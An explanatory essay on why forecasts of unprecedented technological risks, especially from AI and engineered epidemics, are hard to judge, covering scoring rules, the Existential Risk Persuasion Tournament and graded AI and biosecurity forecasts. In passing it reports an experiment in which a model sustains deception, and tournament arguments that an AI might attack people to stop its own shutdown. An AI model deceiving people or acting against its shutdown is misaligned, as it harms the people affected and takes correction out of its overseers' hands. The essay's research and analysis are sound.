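# Why forecasts of unprecedented technological risks go wrong, and what can be done about it

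## What does it mean for a forecast of an unprecedented risk to be wrong?

Technological risk forecasting means estimating how likely a technology is to cause serious harm, and by when. Engineers forecast reactor accidents and the loss of spacecraft, biosecurity specialists forecast engineered epidemics, and a growing number of researchers forecast catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast is usually a probability that an event will happen by a given date, when someone can check it. A risk is unprecedented when the harmful event has never happened, or has happened too rarely for anyone to estimate its frequency from past cases. Insurers can set car premiums using records of millions of crashes, but nobody has such a record for engineered epidemics.

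Forecasters disagree enormously about unprecedented risks. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or a loss on that scale) at 0.1%, while a group of concerned forecasters put it at 25%. At least one group must be badly wrong, but it is much harder to say which one, or even what "wrong" means for an event that will happen once or not at all.

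### One outcome settles little

Strictly, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose an engineer gives a new rocket a 5% chance of exploding on its first flight, and it explodes. The forecast could still have been right, because about one in twenty rockets with a 5% chance of exploding should explode. A safe flight would not have shown that 5% was right either, since a safe flight would also be likely if the chance of an explosion were 1% or 20%.

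A single outcome is still evidence about which forecast was better. An explosion is ten times as likely if the true chance was 50% as it is if the true chance was 5%, so seeing one should shift an observer's odds towards the gloomier forecaster by a factor of ten. For the two AI groups, the outcome both consider more likely would be weak evidence. The sceptics put the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe at 99.9% and the concerned group put it at 75%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.3, which would change few people's minds. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by a factor of 250, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

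Höltgen (2026) generalizes from cases like these in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. He argues that a probability belongs to a method, which turns selected features of a situation into a number, and that we can judge the method by its performance over a set of predictions. Forecasts of unprecedented risks are hard to judge this way because they are few and concern grave events. Höltgen concedes that in such cases it is too much to hope that the probabilities will come out right on so small a set, and that good past performance gives some reason for trust, though possibly a small one.

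### Calibration and the base rate

The usual test of a set of predictions is calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on 100 days, it rains on about 30 of them. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to test forecasters, requires this match for each probability the forecaster uses. Höltgen adopts a looser version, in which the probabilities across a set should add up to the number of events that occur. If the probabilities of ten different dangers sum to 2, any two of them should happen. The looser version suits risk forecasts because they seldom repeat the same probability often enough to check it separately.

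Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which someone gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, or ranges that are too narrow, given what they know. For example, a person who feels 99% sure on 100 occasions and is wrong on 15 of them is overconfident.

*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check, because a forecaster who fails it is clearly doing something wrong, but very different forecasters can pass. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. To be useful, forecasts must also give higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

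Forecasts can be tested only on questions that have resolved, meaning that their answers are known. For *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) gathered 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. One question was whether a Tesla car would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021, and it resolved to "no" when the year ended. Half of the questions had not resolved, and some of those concerned events decades away.

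To get a starting number, forecasters usually choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. They then use the frequency of the event in that set, called the base rate. Höltgen's example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The reference class was presumably women with a particular genetic mutation, and 87% was the base rate among them. Other doctors might have grouped patients differently and reached another figure, and no fact of nature determines which grouping is correct. The choice is even wider for new technologies. The first crewed flight of a new capsule belongs with all crewed flights, all first flights, and all flights by that manufacturer, and the failure rate may differ greatly among these classes. Unprecedented events may have no usable reference class, and constructing a base rate for them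 can be impossible, as a Lawfare article on long-range forecasting concedes.

### Grading a probability

Forecasters also receive scores. The most common is the Brier score, which is (p − o)² averaged over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −log(p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better.

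Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an honest report gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The reason it works takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

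q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on q, so no choice of report can change it. The term (p − q)² vanishes only when p equals q. The best attainable expected score is therefore q(1 − q), as *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, also states. For a forecaster who believes that a danger has a probability of 5%, the numbers come out as follows (with natural logarithms):

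| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% (honest) | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.292 |

An honest forecast scores better than a flat denial of the danger in both columns, but only slightly better in the Brier column. A forecaster who answers 0% to every question about dangers with a 5% chance of occurring will average a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. If disaster strikes, a forecaster who said 5% gets a Brier penalty of 0.90, and one who said "one in a million" gets almost exactly 1, only about a tenth more. Their logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 13.8. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should fit the purpose. Of two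 public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. For rare catastrophes the logarithmic score looks like the better fit, because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss a real danger.

### Chance misses and systematic errors

If it rains after a forecast of a 10% chance, the miss is due to luck. An error is systematic if it recurs in the same direction or from the same cause. Telling systematic errors from bad luck takes many resolved questions. Höltgen gives the example of a forecaster whose probabilities are on average 20 percentage points too high across a large population of questions. The measured error would be below 5 points in at most about a tenth of possible samples of 200 questions, and in 0.4% of samples of 500. A few hundred resolved questions will therefore usually reveal an error of that size, if they fairly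 represent the questions of interest.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) reviews proofs that no test of outcomes can establish that a single forecaster knows the true probabilities. But if two forecasters repeatedly give different probabilities for the same events, enough outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong.

An error can also be either a false alarm, which is a warning about something that does not happen, or a missed danger, which is a harm that nobody warned of. The two are seldom equally bad. In an example from Höltgen, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting soaked without one causes three, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who follows this rule on days with a 30% forecast will carry it needlessly seven times out of ten. People would ordinarily call each of those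 days a false alarm, even though the forecast was accurate and the decision sensible, so a long run of false alarms is not, on its own, a sign of bad forecasting.

Inquiries after a disaster make the opposite mistake by examining only the forecasts that preceded one. If 1,000 calibrated forecasts each give an event a 5% chance, the event will follow about 50 of them. An inquiry into those 50 will find that the event was rated unlikely every time, so the risk will look underestimated even though the forecasts were calibrated. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether anyone had predicted the demand. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that when forecasts are judged this way, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. A fair test has to include the roughly 950 forecasts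 that were not followed by the event.

### Randomness and ignorance

A single probability estimate can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. How the die will land is random, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. The observer also doesn't know what is on the hidden faces, which is epistemic uncertainty. Going by the visible faces, the observer might put the chance of a star at 1/3, but the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on how many of the hidden faces have stars.

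Chance and ignorance produce different errors. Bad luck with the roll averages out over many throws. But if all three hidden faces carry stars, the observer's estimate of 1/3 is too low on every throw, so ignorance causes a systematic error. Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger problem in AI risk. An experiment may show that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still do not know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond. He concludes that analysts should supplement probabilities with other measures of the evidence.

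*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of frontier AI, describes two forms of ignorance. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King later called "radical uncertainty", nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. Radical uncertainty biases any total that an analyst reaches by adding up scenarios, because the total omits scenarios that nobody has thought of.

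Höltgen would draw a less firm line between randomness and ignorance. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, so part of what gamblers had taken for pure chance was ignorance about the wheel. Höltgen seems right, but the distinction is still useful in practice because it draws attention to whether anyone could learn enough to improve the forecast before the decision is due.

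### What makes technological risks hard

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, the atmosphere behaves much as it did last year, and the forecast does not affect whether it rains. Forecasters of technological risk have none of these advantages. Past cases are few, and the system changes between them. Engineers modify a reactor after an accident, so the old failure rate describes the reactor as it was before the changes. AI changes faster. Four laboratories released four major models within 25 days in late 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked.

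People also respond to forecasts, which can change the outcome. Zou and colleagues note that in 2020, predictions about the spread of COVID-19 led governments to impose lockdowns, which slowed the virus. A forecast of deaths without a lockdown may have been accurate and still look badly wrong next to the actual death count. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady pace, which manufacturers helped make true by adopting it as a planning target. Grading such forecasts requires knowing what the forecaster assumed people would do.

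Forecasts of unprecedented risks can also take a long time to grade. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) distinguishes events with a scheduled answer, such as next quarter's growth, from events that can happen at any moment, such as a war or a volcanic eruption that ejects more than 100 cubic kilometres of material. A forecast of the eruption can be graded once the volcano erupts or a set period, say 20 years, passes without an eruption. Interim records are therefore lopsided, because a question about whether something will happen before 2050 can usually resolve early only to "yes". In 2030, forecasters who expected such events soon may already have some correct forecasts, but those who expected none will usually have to wait until 2050 to be proved right.

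*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a subject in which the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow, and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In the most extreme cases, the event would destroy both the forecasters and their records, so anyone grading existential forecasts can only grade those where the catastrophe did not happen.

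### Capability, date and harm

People who seem to disagree about a technology are sometimes making different kinds of forecast. A capability forecast is about what the technology will be able to do, a date forecast is about when it will cross some threshold, and a harm forecast is about the damage that follows.

Capability forecasts are the easiest to grade because they can predict a measurable result. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted how well the best AI model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7% correct and the result was 50.3%. The error was clear within a year. A capability forecast can also fail less obviously, when the predicted score is right but the test did not measure the ability people cared about.

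A forecast date depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires that such machines exist and also that employers use them. The two medians were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which suggests that the evidence constrains them only loosely.

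Harm forecasts are subject to the errors of the other two kinds and add their own, since harm depends on who adopts a technology, who misuses it and what defences exist. Even the timing of adoption is hard to predict. Sarma and colleagues note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely deployed, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee safety. Someone who predicts that laboratories will be able to build a dangerous new virus by 2030, and that it will kill many people, could be right about the capability, a few years out on the date, and entirely wrong about the deaths because a vaccine was ready or nobody released the virus.

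## How accurate have forecasts about new technology been?

Much of the case against trusting experts on new technology rests on a few famous wrong forecasts. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and by the usual account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but by the end of 1942 he was running the first reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

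The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses these stories in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord repeats them in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Both apply them to AI. If an inventor can think his own invention is half a century away two years before it works, a leading researcher's claim that advanced AI is far off should offer little comfort.

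These stories are weaker evidence than they first appear, partly because of details that Ord gives in his footnotes. Rutherford's dismissal spurred Szilard to work on the problem, so the forecast helped to bring about its own failure. Szilard's idea may not have come the very next day, and Rutherford may have been playing down a possibility that worried him. The only evidence for Wright's remark is his own recollection in 1908, when his success had already made it a good story. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10%, and an event with that chance can happen without the estimate being wrong. But anyone who heard only the words "remote possibility" would have prepared for something much less likely than one in ten, so his forecast could mislead people even if the number behind it was reasonable.

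Selection is a bigger problem than any of these details. Suppose experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology and got 99% of them right. An author looking for failures would still have 100 to choose from. Since an author is almost as likely to find a handful of vivid misses if experts are nearly always right as if they are nearly always wrong, those misses should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often experts fail. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also use overlapping examples. This may suggest that clear failures by real experts are rare, because common ones ought to be easy to find, though the three may simply have read one another.

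The anecdotes still have some value because they concern such important inventions. Nuclear energy and flight would both appear on most lists of the hundred most important technologies, so leading figures misjudged at least 2% of the technologies on such a list shortly before they were achieved. This shows that an expert's "never" is not certain, but the usual failure rate could still be 2% or 80%.

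### Grading old forecasts in bulk

Finding the usual failure rate means collecting old forecasts without selecting them by how they turned out, then grading them all. Several teams have tried this, including Fye and colleagues in 2013 and Kott and Perconti in 2018. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed such studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, and found none of them satisfactory. He then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from the team behind the 2013 study, which Mullins published in 2018, but he found that hard to learn from too.

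Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users, millions or billions.

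Other forecasts gave numbers. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the real figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. Both look close, but neither forecast gave a margin of error, so the grader has to decide how close is close enough. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States in 2000 at about 232 million. The two sources the graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

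A hit rate alone would mean little in any case. The old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, as Muehlhauser points out, so nobody can test their calibration. Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. A fair test would compare their forecasts with a crude rule, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line, but the data for this are often missing. Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their versions of random guessing convincing.

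The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in a long study of expert political judgment, published in 2005. He offered experts fixed sets of outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he knew how well a random guesser would do. Forecasts that looked mostly three to five years ahead were less accurate than forecasts of one or two years. Muehlhauser checked the numbers and found a smaller decline than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as proof that experts are no better than chance at five years. But Tetlock's questions were mainly about politics and economics, and few of his ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so there was still no large, well-graded set of long-range forecasts about technology.

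### A tournament on threats to humanity

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of events less than two years away. The rest were experts on particular threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts so that they could argue and revise their forecasts.

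The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled in 2024 and 2030. For questions about later dates, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, because they wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary she wrote with the institute. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

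| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry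 more about engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably reflects different views of how fragile humanity is in general.

Different expectations about how fast AI would advance seem to explain only a small part of the two groups' disagreement about AI. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high under this assumption. Only about two dozen experts answered, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

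The written arguments are further evidence that the dispute was mainly about what advanced AI would do once it existed. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. The other side listed many ways it could happen, from engineered pathogens to attacks on supply chains. They argued that a system might strike first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once. Some teams cited the poor record of past AI predictions as a reason to doubt that advanced AI would arrive soon, while others pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

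### Why nobody changed their mind

After four months of discussion, the two groups were about as far apart as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, since people who share their evidence should usually move closer together. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where the outcome would not soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

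Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations for the failure to converge. One said that he had never changed his mind about much in a comment thread, and wished there had been calls where people could question each other's assumptions. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and working in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. These complaints are plausible, and they make the failure less informative, because a poor format could have prevented agreement even among people who were willing to learn.

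The commenters also criticized the expert sample. They cited figures from the full report showing that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long interested in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who volunteer to spend months arguing about human extinction may well worry about it more than their colleagues. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

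### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the two groups did. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. AI progressed further on all four than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

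| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned each actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But they were far from independent, because progress in language models drove all of them, and a forecaster who misjudged that progress would miss several questions at once. The results therefore favour the experts, but much less strongly than the factor of 65 suggests. Even the experts thought that three of the four outcomes were unlikely.

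In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, the best MATH score was about four times as high as forecasters had expected. XPT participants had months to take that result into account, since they could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, but they still underestimated later progress on the same test.

Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction, by being too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate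 only for AI. It is therefore hard to credit their better AI forecasts to expertise alone.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

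The no-change rule succeeded partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, a forecast of no change must have done badly. The rule is also flawed as a guide to disasters. It always predicts that an unprecedented event will not happen, so it scores very well every year until the event occurs. Trend extrapolation is more useful, but it needs a trend, and there is none for human extinction.

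### Can short-run accuracy settle the long-run dispute?

The tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. If the most accurate participants had all been worried about AI, or all relaxed about it, outsiders would have had a reason to side with them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

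Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run risk despite this result, because thirty-eight questions are too few to detect a weak relationship. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted by one commenter. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, we can't learn from the events of 2024 which of them is right about 2100. For now, neither sceptics citing the superforecasters' general record nor worried experts citing the AI results can prove how large the risk is.

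Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would count strongly in the experts' favour and a "no" only slightly against them.

### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey about results expected during 2025. The median forecast was basically right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close for tests of computer use and software repair. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects this was partly because some forecasters relied on a sense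 that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Simply extending trends had beaten individual participants in the XPT.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about the 2025 forecasts. In aggregate, they were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. So the errors went in both directions even for one technology in one year.

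The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel's forecasts are far more modest than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from heads of AI laboratories. Its early record suggests that its forecasts of test scores have been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

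A reader pointed out that the test set behind that result had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier leading models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The jump in the headline score therefore came from a few problems, and it exaggerates how much more AI could do than before. The experts had still greatly underestimated the score they were asked to predict.

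The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another set of forecasts by the panel that soon looked too low. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. About four-fifths of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks. The forecasts were for the end of December, so they were not yet wrong, but they left little room for further progress.

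Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but on some questions they now expect faster progress. They forecast that a model will complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts forecast 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a definition that requires it to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

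Nobody can check those dates yet, but the direction of revisions gives some evidence about their accuracy. If forecasters make full use of the evidence they have, their next revision should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews AGI forecasts from groups of experts, all of which had moved their dates earlier in recent years. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that the old dates were systematically too late, though a few years of surprising news could produce the same pattern by luck. The article concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. The shift has also been uneven on the institute's panel, where, over nine months, 15% of panellists substantially raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 and 11% substantially lowered it.

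The best-known forecast to err in the opposite direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and surpassing humans within about three years. When the forecasters graded the early part of the scenario in 2026, they found that progress had been slower than predicted. Even so, their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the expected dates slightly earlier. The scenario may still be closer to the truth than a panel whose median for AGI is 2050. If AI reaches the scenario's milestones a year or two late, nearly every dated prediction would be wrong by a strict standard, but policymakers who had prepared for it would have been much better placed than those who had planned for the middle of the century.

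### Almost no graded forecasts of harm

Nearly all the AI forecasts graded so far concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. Very few forecasts of harm from AI appear to have been resolved. The 38 resolved XPT questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress, but the institute's account of them mentions no forecast of damage caused by AI. Forecasts of how much AI helps people with biology come closer, but they concern a step towards harm rather than harm itself.

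AI has caused harm that someone could have forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, biased hiring decisions and leaks of private data. Grading forecasts of these incidents would require probabilities that people had stated beforehand and a consistent way of counting the incidents. A database built from reports grows when journalists pay more attention, even if the technology is no more dangerous.

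The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* now provides some of the missing forecasts. Its panel estimates the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, the chance of a smaller harmful event, and financial losses from cybercrime. We will probably learn more about accuracy from the forecasts of smaller harms than from those of catastrophe. In the XPT, experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.01%, so if none occurs by then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003. Cybercrime, however, causes losses every year, so a few years of results can show whether a forecaster consistently expects too much or too little damage.

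## Do forecasters misjudge test results and real-world effects in opposite directions?

The closest thing to a forecast of harm from AI that has been checked against results comes from biology. Forecasters predicted how soon AI would match leading virologists on a difficult test, and how many beginners would succeed at laboratory work with AI's help. AI matched the virologists years earlier than most forecasters expected, but the beginners who used it did far worse than forecast. If forecasters usually err this way, they expect high scores too late and overestimate how much those scores will change what people can do.

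### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about failed experiments. Each describes what a researcher did and saw, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely problem. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, developed the test with other groups, who looked for questions that a web search would not answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

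The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters made before anyone had compared AI with teams of virologists on this test. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams on the test.

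Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. AI had probably also passed another of the study's thresholds, for long written answers about biological risk. As with the AI tests in the XPT, the forecasters had expected slower progress.

Taken at face value, the two findings meant that the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic had already risen fivefold. The experts thought precautions could undo most of such an increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. All these figures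 depend on the experts' judgment of how much a capable AI would help someone in practice, which nobody had yet measured on any scale.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities in biology, measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

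The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the AI users and five of the other participants did. While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results. The table gives the median forecasts from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, and adds the ratio between the two columns.

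| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, so the virologists, who knew most about the work, made the worst forecasts. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems too strong. It appeared in just over 75% of random resamples of the forecasters, and none of the four differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

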